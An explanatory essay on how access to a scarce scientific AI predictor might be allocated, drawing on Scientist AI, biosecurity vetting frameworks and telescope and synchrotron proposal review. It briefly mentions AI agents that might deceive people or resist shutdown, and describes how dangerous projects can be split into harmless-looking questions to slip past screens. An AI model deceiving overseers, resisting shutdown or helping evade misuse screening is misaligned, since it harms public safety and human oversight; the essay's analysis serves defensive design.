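# Allocating questions to a scarce scientific AI among researchers and nations

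## What a scientific predictor is and why access to it would be scarce

A scientific predictor is an AI that answers scientific questions with explanations and probabilities and has no goals of its own. A chemist might ask one how likely a certain compound is to block a certain enzyme. The predictor would return a probability and the reasoning behind it, and the chemist would decide what to do next. Nobody has finished building such a system. If somebody does, people will probably want more answers than it can produce, or than the law lets its operator provide. The operator is the company, institute or public body that runs the predictor and controls access to it. Some rule will then have to determine who gets to ask. Observatories and research funders have faced this problem for decades, and AI companies now face a version of it.

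### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed design for a scientific predictor. Bengio and his colleagues worry about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act to reach goals. A capable enough agent might deceive people or resist being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would understand the world without having goals.

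A scientific predictor has two parts. A world model generates theories to explain observations and weights each theory by its probability. An inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of Y given X. Given the world model, every question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained inference machine cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real machine only approximates this ideal, and the approximation improves with more computation.

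A sequel, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, puts this into symbols. Start with prior beliefs P₀ and a dataset Dₙ of n statements. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, which is what those beliefs become after taking the data into account:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The predictor Q is trained so that Q(y | x) approximates Pₙ(y | x). A sentence from a journal enters the data as "this paper, on this date, claimed that the compound blocks the enzyme". This leaves open whether the compound actually blocks the enzyme, and Q assigns a probability to that. An ordinary language model, by contrast, learns to continue human text, so it can pick up what people tend to say along with what is true.

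Q can answer quickly, in one pass through a neural network, or slowly. In the slow mode, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. Q estimates how likely each one is, and the system then averages over them. Slow answers should be better, but they take more computing. A deployment layer between Q and the user compares the odds of some specified harm if the answer is released with the odds if it is withheld. If the logarithm of the ratio between them exceeds a threshold, the layer withholds the answer.

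The 2026 paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the proof relies heavily on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. The paper lists requirements for the step that labels the data but offers no finished algorithm for it. It also does not address people who use an honest predictor to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues had already conceded in the 2025 proposal that someone could ask how to build a dangerous new weapon, report back what happened, and ask again, using the predictor as the planning half of an agent. Even if the design works perfectly, safety still depends partly on who may ask it questions.

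### What exists in 2026

Scientist AI is a research programme. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue it with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. Two months later, LawZero (2026) reported that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million to develop the system.

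Today's strongest scientific AIs are general models, which companies build for every kind of work and sell access to, and they often run as agents. Their best-known result, presented in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, and OpenAI's agents proved that it can. General models do not lead in every field. In molecular biology, a protein model with only 111 million parameters, tiny by current standards, beat the earlier leading methods, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

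Nobody has yet had to wait for access to a Scientist AI, so the evidence on AI access comes from general models, whose operators already have to choose whom to serve.

### Why there would not be enough to go round

Access to a predictor could be scarce because computing power is limited, because people must review risky questions, because the law forbids some uses or users, or because the operator chooses to restrict it. Spending more money does a lot to ease shortages of computing power and reviewers, but much less to change legal limits or the operator's choice.

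Limited computing capacity could make access scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens, the word fragments models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows about 3.4-fold. If both rates held for a year, demand per unit of capacity would nearly triple. Current demand and capacity are far less certain than their growth rates. Epoch AI puts demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and the capacity of the chips it studied between 500 million and 20 billion, so it is unclear whether the shortage has started.

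An operator with money can buy more computing, but only slowly. By another estimate from Epoch AI, the best-funded AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which leaves plenty for a new bidder. But the policy researcher Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that supply cannot grow quickly, because chip factories, memory plants and makers of gas turbines all need years of notice and a firm customer. Even a company as rich as Meta has run into the limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models when demand exceeded capacity. Meta told its staff to conserve tokens.

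Access is also limited by the supply of people qualified to review questions for danger. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a vaccine team or from somebody planning an attack, and automatic filters are crude. The AI Downside's *‘A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money’* (2026), a collection of forum complaints, reports that an assistant refused a Swiss researcher for typing "epidemiology". One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but a knowledgeable person would catch that kind of mistake. If each review took two hours, a dozen full-time specialists could check about 10,000 questions a year, and their salaries would be trivial beside the cost of the chips. It is harder to find a dozen people who understand the science, can judge the danger and have the trust of both the operator and the government, and a bigger salary budget only helps over several years.

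Access can also be scarce because the law restricts it. When a government orders an operator to stop serving certain people, as the United States did in June 2026 with foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models, a laboratory abroad cannot pay to regain access, even if the operator has spare capacity. It can still spend money on lobbying or on building a substitute.

The remaining possibility is that an operator chooses to ration access. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was "not available to the public". OpenAI, which also runs a programme for academic researchers, first released a weaker model, GPT-6 Astra, to what it called "a limited set of organizations". An operator might hold a model back because it is still testing for dangers, wants to make the discoveries itself, or needs the chips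 for research. Heim cites reports that about 60% of the companies' computing goes to research and development rather than to users. A higher offer will persuade an operator that is waiting for a better price, but one that fears misuse shouldn't sell at any price. Even in an ordinary shortage, access does not always go to the highest bidder. Heim says companies currently prefer usage limits to higher prices, so that everybody gets some experience of the product.

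Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. At that pace, a researcher denied access to the best released model would wait a few months for an open model of similar capability. The gap is larger when measured against models that companies keep to themselves. In a field where whoever publishes first gets the credit, a delay of a few months can still mean losing all of it.

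### A query and a telescope hour

Access to a scientific predictor is like telescope time, up to a point. A year has a limited number of dark hours, and when one team uses an hour, other teams generally cannot. A committee can divide the hours because an hour is a unit everyone understands.

A question put to a scientific AI can be split into several, and the computing needed varies widely from one question to another. OpenAI split the Navier–Stokes problem into its official variants and gave them to separate groups of agents, some looking for a proof and some for a disproof. A related problem about fluids without viscosity took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. Navier–Stokes itself took a group of roughly 10,000 agents and some 130 billion output tokens, with an answer 88 hours after the first launch. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's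 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate of $50 per million tokens, Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million.

If those 130 billion tokens were spread over 10,000 questions instead, each would get 13 million tokens, worth about $650. Because one ambitious question can use as much computing as 10,000 modest ones, a rule that allocates queries without capping the computing for each does not determine how much anyone gets. The useful unit is the query slot, which consists of one answered question together with its computing and human review. How much a slot can accomplish will change quickly. R&D World reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bets the company could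 redo the proof for a hundredth of the cost by September 2027. Cheaper answers would not necessarily shorten the queue, since researchers would move on to harder questions.

Because questions are easy to divide, a team can also submit one project as ten requests to improve its chances, and a person with bad intentions can split a dangerous question into ten that look harmless. But a question can usually be postponed or asked again, whereas an astronomer who misses a supernova cannot observe it later.

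Telescope data and a predictor's answers are both easy to copy, but copying matters more for the answers. Telescope data often takes months of analysis to interpret, whereas a predictor's answer comes with an explanation, so whoever copies it gets nearly everything the original asker got. Enough copied answers can also help train a competing model, which is known as distillation.

LawZero wants AI to be a "global public good", according to *LawZero*, the World Economic Forum's short profile of the organisation. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. A published answer nearly fits that definition, but when one team uses a query slot, another team goes without.

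Two further differences make a predictor harder to share than a telescope. First, some answers are dangerous. An observatory's committee can mostly ignore what else applicants might do with their results, because a picture of a distant galaxy harms nobody. Second, the operator may compete with the researchers who use the predictor. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour that it later traced to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI says that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios says this raises the question of whether researchers can trust these tools with unpublished work. Reviewers of telescope proposals also see other people's ideas early, but they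 can't put 10,000 agents to work on those ideas the same day.

### Ten thousand slots and fifty thousand requests

If a predictor has 10,000 query slots a year and its operator receives 50,000 requests, each for one slot, the oversubscription ratio (the amount requested divided by the amount available) is 5 to 1. The operator will have to turn down 40,000 requests, whatever rule it picks. Serving everyone would take five times the computing and, if every question needs a human check, five times the reviewers, assuming demand does not grow.

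An allocation rule has to trade off four aims:

- **Scientific value:** the slots go to the questions whose answers would advance knowledge most.
- **Fairness:** people with equally good questions have an equal chance, whatever their employer, wealth or passport.
- **Safety:** dangerous answers stay away from people who would misuse them.
- **Avoiding rivalry between states:** no government concludes that it must build its own predictor, perhaps in a hurry and with less care.

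Scientific value, fair access and safety can conflict. Suppose the operator takes the 10,000 requests that scientific reviewers rank highest, and 8,000 of them come from a handful of rich countries with well-equipped laboratories. That may be the best use of the predictor in the reviewers' judgment, but it gives every other government a reason to want its own. If the operator instead reserves 4,000 slots for the rest of the world, up to 2,000 of the requests from rich countries lose their places to questions that the reviewers ranked lower. Refusing every question about viruses would make the predictor safer but would also exclude vaccine research.

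Legitimacy also matters. It is the acceptance of a decision as rightful, including by those who lose from it, and it depends on what people believe about the rule as well as on what the rule does. An operator could choose the 10,000 best questions and still lack legitimacy if rejected applicants think it favours its own staff. They might accept a cruder method more readily if they could see how it worked. Because the operator rejects four in five requests every year, it will have turned down most of the people who deal with it. Researchers who think the refusal was fair can apply again, but a government that thinks it was unfair may have the money to stop applying and build its own predictor.

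## Checking who may ask and which questions are refused

An operator with 50,000 requests for 10,000 slots can first remove requests from people who are not allowed to use the predictor and questions that are too dangerous to answer. It then has to compare only the remaining requests on merit. Most of the detailed rules for this screening come from biology.

### From application to appeal

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose that operators check applicants more strictly the more dangerous the tool is. The lightest check is an automated test of an email address or phone number, plus some evidence that the applicant belongs to a relevant institution or group. For a more dangerous tool, the operator also confirms the applicant's identity, perhaps by video call, and looks for evidence of a scientific career, such as publications. Anyone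 who wants to download the most dangerous tools must have a specific project, which the operator confirms by reading grant documents or calling a colleague. Carter and Butchello relax each requirement by one step if the tool stays on the operator's computers, as a scientific predictor would, because the operator can then watch how people use it.

Asking applicants for their purpose gives the operator something to compare with their later questions, although anyone can lie. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) describes two hypothetical users whose results resemble parts of a virus. One said she is developing an influenza vaccine, so a reviewer lets her continue. The other said he studies mitochondrial genomes, and the mismatch leads to a closer investigation.

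After checking who is asking, the operator checks the question. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse the right biology questions, recommends refusing the most dangerous material to almost everyone, limiting a second category to verified scientists with institutional oversight, and leaving the rest unrestricted. When software flags a question, a person should decide what to do. Feldman and his colleagues would also require human review before an operator suspends anyone.

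Appeals are the least developed step. Feldman and colleagues leave them to each operator. OpenAI offers a life-science model called GPT-Rosalind. In *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, it tells applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in their notice, or to contact customer support if the next step is unclear. The document mentions no independent reviewer.

### Institutions, people or questions

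An operator can focus on vetting institutions, people or questions. Feldman and his colleagues favour vetting institutions. A researcher would apply through her university or company, which would vouch for her and lose access if it repeatedly vouched for people who caused trouble. The United States already controls access to dangerous pathogens in a similar way. The government decides who is legally barred, and each registered laboratory controls access day to day.

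OpenAI also vets institutions. It launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide that September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Approval for the Discovery tier, which covers everyday work such as analysing data, does not give access to the stronger models in the Research tier. Academic laboratories at American universities can apply through a special plan, while others need a business agreement with OpenAI.

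Vetting individuals helps people who have no employer to vouch for them, but operators may give them less access. In Anthropic's programme for security researchers, independent applicants can get only the Defense tier, while enterprise customers can apply for every tier, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. For academic science, it combines individual vetting with vouching. It verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add the other researchers, according to *Expanding support for scientists*.

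An operator can screen questions without knowing who is asking, so it can apply the same screening to everybody. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it used a classifier, a smaller AI that looks for risky requests, to send almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later update cut the number of diverted questions by about 85% in testing. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic has since let vetted life scientists apply for access to its Mythos models.

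Screening questions is difficult because honest and dangerous ones can be identical. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Many specialised biology models cannot help tell such questions apart because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, they cannot take intent into account or refuse a request. A scientific predictor could estimate the odds of harm from an answer, but those odds depend on who receives it.

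### The quota on AlphaFold Server

AlphaFold Server, which predicts the structures of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, relies much more on usage limits than on vetting. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold Server* describes the service as free for non-commercial research. Each user gets 30 predictions a day, according to Scientist in Progress' *AlphaFold 3*, a personal blog post. A training course from EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, gives a limit of 5,000 tokens per prediction, where a token is one building block of a protein, DNA or RNA, or one atom of a smaller molecule. Together, these limits cap each user at 150,000 tokens a day and prevent anyone from using up the system with one enormous request.

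The terms also restrict what people do with the results. Users may not train machine-learning models on them or put them into docking or screening software, which researchers use to search for drugs. Another limit is that users can only choose small molecules from a fixed list. Scientist in Progress suggests that this limit has a commercial motive, which is to protect the drug-discovery business of Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind.

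Researchers who want to run AlphaFold 3 themselves must request the model's parameters and give the address of their organisation's public website. Google grants access "at Google's sole discretion" and aims to reply within two or three business days, according to the request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*. Boston University tells its researchers to expect a reply in a few hours to a few days.

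Equal quotas work well when everyone's share is large enough to be useful. If 50,000 people each wanted one of the predictor's 10,000 slots, an equal quota would give each of them a fifth of a slot, which is not enough for one answer.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 questions are dangerous, and that an automatic screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 45 dangerous questions and 999 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the flagged questions are dangerous, even though the screen classifies 98% of all questions correctly. The numbers are invented, but any screen for something this rare will mostly produce false alarms unless it almost never flags a harmless question.

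If the operator automatically refuses everything the screen flags, it turns away 22 honest questions for every dangerous one. People could review the flagged questions instead. At two hours each, the 1,044 reviews would take one specialist a little over a working year, whereas checking all 50,000 questions would take about 60 specialists a year. The operator could save more time by screening only the 10,000 questions that win a slot, which would leave about 209 to review, but it would then need a waiting list to fill the slots left by refused questions.

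Reviewers make mistakes too. One who approved every flagged question without reading it would be right 96% of the time, which makes it hard to stay alert. Suppose the reviewers correctly refuse 40 of the 45 dangerous questions but also refuse 5% of the honest ones, or about 50. Most of the refused questions would then be honest, which is a strong reason to allow appeals to somebody who did not make the original decision.

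False alarms would also fall mainly on a few fields. If the 999 honest questions flagged were all among 5,000 about viruses and toxins, a fifth of the honest researchers in those fields would face a delay, while astronomers would face none.

The operator could try to catch more dangerous questions with a broader screen, or by vetting people first. Suppose the broader screen catches 98% of dangerous questions but flags 10% of honest ones. Suppose vetting keeps out 40 of the 50 dangerous questions, along with a tenth of the honest ones, before the original screen checks the rest. If reviewers make no mistakes, the results are:

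| Design | Dangerous questions answered | Honest questions delayed for review | Honest questions turned away unread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original screen | 5 | 999 | 0 |
| Broader screen | 1 | 4,995 | 0 |
| Vetting, then original screen | 1 | 899 | 4,995 |

The broader screen needs about six reviewers, and the version with vetting about one, plus whoever does the vetting. On these numbers, hiring the extra reviewers looks much better than turning away 4,995 honest requests unread. But this comparison depends on the screen working equally well against everyone. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a screen would catch fewer of their questions.

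### Projects spread over many questions

Screening questions one at a time works especially badly when somebody spreads a project over many of them. Each question can look like normal science, and the danger may appear only when they are read together. If a project consisted of ten honest-looking questions, the screen in the example would flag each with a probability of 2%, so the chance of at least one alarm would be about 18%, instead of 90%. A reviewer who saw only the flagged question would probably approve it.

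The operator has to look at a user's questions over time. Carter and Butchello report that even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of a user's queries can reveal unusual use. Tom's Guide reports in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that Anthropic cut off researchers because of such a pattern, although their individual requests could look legitimate.

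Monitoring only works if the operator knows which questions come from the same person. Somebody with ten accounts looks like ten people with one question each. The best argument for checking identity may be that it lets the operator connect these questions, even if the check rejects hardly anybody. Colleagues could still divide a project between them, which is a reason to monitor institutions as well.

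Monitoring has a drawback for honest researchers, because it gives the operator a record of their unpublished ideas. That is uncomfortable if the operator also does research. One expert Carter and Butchello interviewed said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Some dangerous users will still get through. Feldman and his colleagues concede that a government could set up a front institution and that a patient insider with a real job would be hard to detect.

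### Three tiers of access

Strict checks on everybody would be wasteful if most people could manage with a weaker system. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose sorting AI systems into three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** has deliberately limited abilities. Anybody can use it anonymously or download it.
- **AI for Exploration** is for research and development. Users of its stronger systems may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
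- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations can use them, for approved purposes, and the operator records what they do.

Toh and Jain rate each system on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of its use in a particular field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). The highest rating determines the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

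Under MAIAM, a scientific predictor would score very low on autonomy, because it only answers questions. But a low score on one measure cannot offset a high score on another, so a predictor as capable as the best AI systems would still go in the top tier. An independent mathematician with a harmless but difficult question would then need a vetted organisation behind her. MAIAM is too blunt because it classifies the system and mostly ignores the question. Sorting the questions, as *BioTIER* does, would let her ask hers.

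Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the tiers. They concede that this depends on capable institutions and on evaluation methods that are still new. They also accept that restricting the best systems concentrates power, and that broad access to the middle tier only reduces this problem. Some developers will publish powerful models regardless of the rules, and other developers' models will leak.

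Open models limit what any of these checks can achieve. Tse, Galeev and colleagues explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that once developers publish a model, they can no longer control access to it, monitor its use or withdraw it. If open models stay about four months behind the best released ones, denying a dangerous user access to a released model delays that user by about that long, unless developers of open models hold back the dangerous abilities. The delay could still be useful if it gave others time to prepare defences.

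### The advantage of a well-known employer

Vetting also favours people at famous institutions. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A good scientist at a two-year-old institute may lack the institutional email address, list of publications and office for handling paperwork that a professor at a well-known university has.

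Feldman and colleagues reply that an established institution could sponsor an outsider. But the sponsor would suffer if the outsider misused the tool, so it has good reason to refuse people it does not know. Feldman and colleagues would also treat a sponsor's refusal as a sign of risk, so a lack of connections could look like evidence of bad intent. They see little reason for people without an institution to have independent access to tools that could design pandemic agents. That is plausible for such tools, but it does not justify denying the same people a predictor's answers about geology.

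Accepting different kinds of evidence is better than insisting on the usual credentials. Carter and Butchello would accept a reasonable explanation from an applicant who lacks them, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to decide instead of an automated check. They also argue that access through the operator's computers can help poorer researchers, who may lack the equipment or expertise to run a downloaded model. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, plans a platform with tiered access for users around the world. A funder like CEPI could vouch for the scientists it already supports.

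The contract remains a burden despite these replies. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants about background checks and whether a named person is responsible for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They must also cover third-party claims arising from use that breaks the terms, unless they are government bodies that the law prevents from agreeing to this. OpenAI can suspend customers at its sole discretion, without a refund. A laboratory of five people, without a large university's lawyers and security staff, might decide not to apply.

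## How telescope and synchrotron committees rank proposals

After turning away ineligible people and dangerous questions, an operator may still have nearly five acceptable requests for every slot. Most large research facilities face the same kind of choice and make it by merit review, in which other scientists rank proposals by their expected scientific value. The James Webb and Hubble space telescopes are the best examples. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs the review for both and publishes its procedures and results.

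### From the call to the telescope

In August 2025, STScI invited proposals for Webb's fifth year of observing, with a deadline of 15 October. Under STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, scientists of any nationality or affiliation may apply, and they need no institutional endorsement. A proposal consists of a form listing the targets and a document making the scientific case. Applicants must leave out their names and anything else that would identify them, including claims to earlier work. STScI received 2,930 proposals, a record for any major observatory, according to *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026). It disqualified 75, mostly because they were too long, changed the template or revealed who wrote them.

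Reviewers declare their conflicts of interest before they start. Under the Hubble rules in *HST Cycle 34 Discussion Panelist Orientation* (Peeples, 2026), a reviewer may not judge a proposal if she, a relative or a close collaborator is on the team, or if she is on a directly competing proposal. Working at the same university as an applicant doesn't count as a conflict.

Five reviewers then grade each Webb proposal. According to STScI's *JWST How Your Proposal is Evaluated*, they give separate grades for its impact within its own narrow field (I), its impact on other fields (O), and its suitability for Webb (S), which includes whether the science really requires that telescope. The final grade is a plain average:

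G = (I + O + S) / 3

On Hubble's version of the scale, 1 is the best grade and 5 the worst. A proposal with grades of 1, 2 and 5 averages about 2.7, so it ranks below one with grades of 2, 3 and 1, which averages 2. The third grade measures how much the proposal needs Hubble, so an outstanding idea that another telescope could test just as well can rank below a good idea that only Hubble can test. Committees allocating a scientific predictor should also grade how much each question needs it, because a weaker or open model could answer many of the questions people send it.

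Panels discuss only the proposals with the best preliminary grades, about the top third for Webb. A Hubble panellist can ask to bring back one of the others, but Peeples says these very rarely win time. At the meeting, anyone with a conflict leaves, one reviewer summarises the proposal, and the panel discusses it without comparing it to any other. Everybody except the chair and vice-chair then grades it again. The panel can adjust the resulting list, for example to avoid choosing several similar projects, but only by comparing proposals in pairs.

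STScI gives each Webb panel a pool of hours in proportion to the hours its applicants requested, and the panel recommends proposals in order of rank until the pool runs out. Committees made up mainly of panel chairs handle the largest proposals. STScI ranks many of the smallest by their grades alone, without discussion. It never merges all the proposals into a single ranking.

Hubble's panels learn who the applicants are only after fixing their rankings. They can then tell the director that a team seems to lack the expertise for its project, but they cannot lower its rank. Peeples says this step exists partly to relieve astronomers' anxieties about anonymous review. The step is worth the hour or two it takes, because astronomers have to see the review as legitimate, in addition to it producing good results.

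STScI's director makes the final decision. For Webb's fifth year, STScI announced the results on 13 March 2026, and observations began on 1 July, eight and a half months after the deadline. Staff still had to check that each observation was technically possible and didn't repeat an earlier one. A successful team may have to wait longer, because some observations are only possible at certain times of year. About 20% of the fifth year's observing time goes to projects left over from earlier rounds.

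The panellists are astronomers who often want time on the same telescope. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) shows that their proposals succeeded about as often as everyone else's, at 10% compared with 9%. But 7 of the 28 proposals that panellists sent to their own panels succeeded, compared with 18 of the 215 they sent to other panels. The first group is small, and panellists don't vote on their own proposals, but a rejected applicant could reasonably wonder whether colleagues recognised a friend's work. An operator should publish figures like these, as STScI does, and send reviewers' own requests to a different panel.

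### How many requests fail

Webb is now far more oversubscribed than the imaginary predictor, whose ratio is 5 to 1. For Webb's sixth year of observing, which starts in July 2027, astronomers submitted 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours, according to STScI's news page for observers, *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. STScI is offering 7,700 hours, so the ratio is 18 to 1, up from 12.5 to 1 a year earlier. For Hubble, *HST Cycle 34* (Hamanowicz 2026) reports 780 observing proposals requesting 20,487 orbits, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1.

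These ratios partly reflect how astronomers respond to rejection. Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024) quotes Burçin Mutlu-Pakdil, an astronomer at Dartmouth College, as saying she writes a proposal every other month. If astronomers expect most proposals to fail, they submit more of them, which raises the ratio further. An operator with 50,000 requests may therefore not need five times the capacity, because some of the requests would disappear if applicants expected to succeed.

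### Beam time at a synchrotron

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped machine that produces intense X-rays, which scientists use to study things such as proteins and battery materials. It can serve dozens of experiments at once because the X-rays leave the ring along many beamlines, each with its own instruments. A team typically gets a few days, counted in eight-hour shifts. A facility can have a long waiting list for one beamline and spare time on another.

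Scientific ranking is only part of the process. Beamline staff check whether the experiment would work there, and safety specialists check the samples, which may be toxic, radioactive or infectious. The safety check is separate, so an excellent proposal can still fail it. Before the visit, the team also has to declare what it is actually bringing. A predictor's operator could likewise approve a project on merit and then screen each question when it arrives.

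Many synchrotrons also have a rapid-access route for small, urgent jobs, such as testing whether a new protein crystal is good enough to study. The applicant writes a short case, a few people review it, and the measurement can follow within weeks. For protein crystallography, some facilities give a block of shifts to a group of laboratories to divide among their own projects, because nobody can predict months ahead which crystals will be ready.

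Synchrotrons face the same complaints about fairness as telescopes. Mike Dunne, who directs the Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser in California, told Physics Today that "the oversubscription rate is high, and no system is perfect".

### Hiding the applicants' names

Hubble's reviewers used to know who had written each proposal. In *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, Reid (2014) found that proposals led by men had a higher success rate in each of 11 consecutive rounds. The gap in any one round was small enough to be luck, but if each round were a coin toss, the chance of the same sex coming out ahead in all 11 would be about one in a thousand.

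STScI began removing information about applicants in stages, and in 2018 it introduced dual-anonymous review, in which neither applicants nor reviewers know each other's names. *Dual-anonymization yields promising results for reducing gender bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) compared 11 rounds before the changes with five rounds after they began. The data covered 15,545 applications, with success rates of 23% for men and 19% for women, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2020). Women were significantly more likely to succeed after the changes than before. Male reviewers rated women's proposals lower than men's in the last round before the change, but not in the three later rounds the study examined.

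In Hubble's first fully anonymous round, 8.7% of women's proposals and 8.0% of men's succeeded, according to *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2019). *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports that men were ahead again in the next three rounds, but concludes that anonymity probably made the outcomes more equal. Christine Chen, who leads science policy for Webb, told Physics Today that Hubble's gender bias fell from about 5% to around 1%.

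Nobody randomly assigned proposals to named and anonymous review, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. Reid had already found a smaller gap among people with recent doctorates, so a younger applicant pool would narrow the gap without any reform. The change in men's ratings is better evidence because it shows that reviewers behaved differently. Anonymity also seems to help newcomers. Physics Today reports that students led 12% of successful Webb proposals in 2023, compared with 1–2% before dual-anonymous review.

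Anonymous review could offset some of the advantage that vetting gives to people with well-known employers. The staff who check for misuse need to know who is asking, but the scientists who rank the questions don't. An operator should give the two jobs to different people and withhold the names from the scientists.

### Applicants who review each other

The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a group of radio telescopes in Chile, receives about 1,700 proposals a year and accepts about 240. John Carpenter, an ALMA scientist, told Physics Today that its old panels needed 150 reviewers, each of whom had to read about 100 proposals. In 2019 ALMA tested distributed peer review, in which each team that applies must review some of the other teams' proposals. ALMA now uses this method for nearly all proposals, except the roughly 40 largest, and disqualifies the proposal of any team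 that doesn't complete its reviews.

Other observatories have adopted the same idea. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which manages about 1,800 proposals a year, reviews around half of them this way. The Gemini Observatory uses it for a programme that accepts proposals every month, which would be hard if a panel had to meet each time. Webb may follow, as STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* warns that people who lead proposals in the current round may have to review in the next one.

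Distributed review doesn't seem to have changed how women fare at ALMA. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) compares eight rounds of panel review with five of distributed review and finds no statistically significant difference between the two systems in how proposals led by men and women ranked. The comparison could have missed a small effect, and equal treatment of men and women doesn't show that reviewers pick the best science.

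Meredith MacGregor of Johns Hopkins University told Physics Today that most people she knows are frustrated with the system and that the process "seems chaotic". Critics worry that students do the reviewing, that unusual projects don't reach anyone who understands them, and that reviewers are competing with the applicants for telescope time. Nando Patat, who runs ESO's proposal office, replies that surveys of applicants suggest junior scientists' feedback is at least as good as senior scientists'. The lack of discussion is harder to defend. Carpenter accepts that reviewers sometimes misunderstand a proposal and change their minds when somebody explains it. ALMA lets reviewers revise their assessments after reading other reviewers' assessments, but they do so in only about 8% of cases.

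The great advantage of distributed review for a predictor is that the number of reviewers grows with the number of requests. A selfish reviewer would gain almost nothing by marking down a few of 50,000 competitors, though groups of applicants could still agree to praise each other's questions. The bigger problem is that a scientist who reads a rival's question might take it straight to another AI. Distributed review would also send any dangerous question that got through the screen to several strangers, so it would suit geology much better than virology.

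### How often reviewers agree

Patat also measured how much a proposal's result depends on who reviews it. In *Peer Review Under Review* (2018), he analysed about 15,000 ESO proposals and more than 140,000 grades that reviewers gave before their panels met. When one reviewer placed a proposal in the top quarter, another reviewer on the same panel did so about a third of the time, compared with a quarter of the time expected by chance.

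Averaging several reviewers' opinions makes rankings more consistent. Patat estimated that two separate panels of six would agree on about 55% of the proposals in the top quarter, but only about a third of those in the middle, which is barely better than chance.

If panels judging the predictor's 50,000 requests were about as consistent, a second set of panels would replace roughly 4,500 of the 10,000 winners. Merit review would still do much better than chance at finding the strongest questions. But an operator could not honestly tell most applicants rejected near the cut-off that their questions were worse than the accepted ones. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz concede that Webb had to reject many excellent proposals that its reviewers liked. Alison Hatt, a consultant who studied peer review for a synchrotron in Berkeley, recommends drawing lots among proposals ranked in the middle.

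### Emergencies and the people who built the instrument

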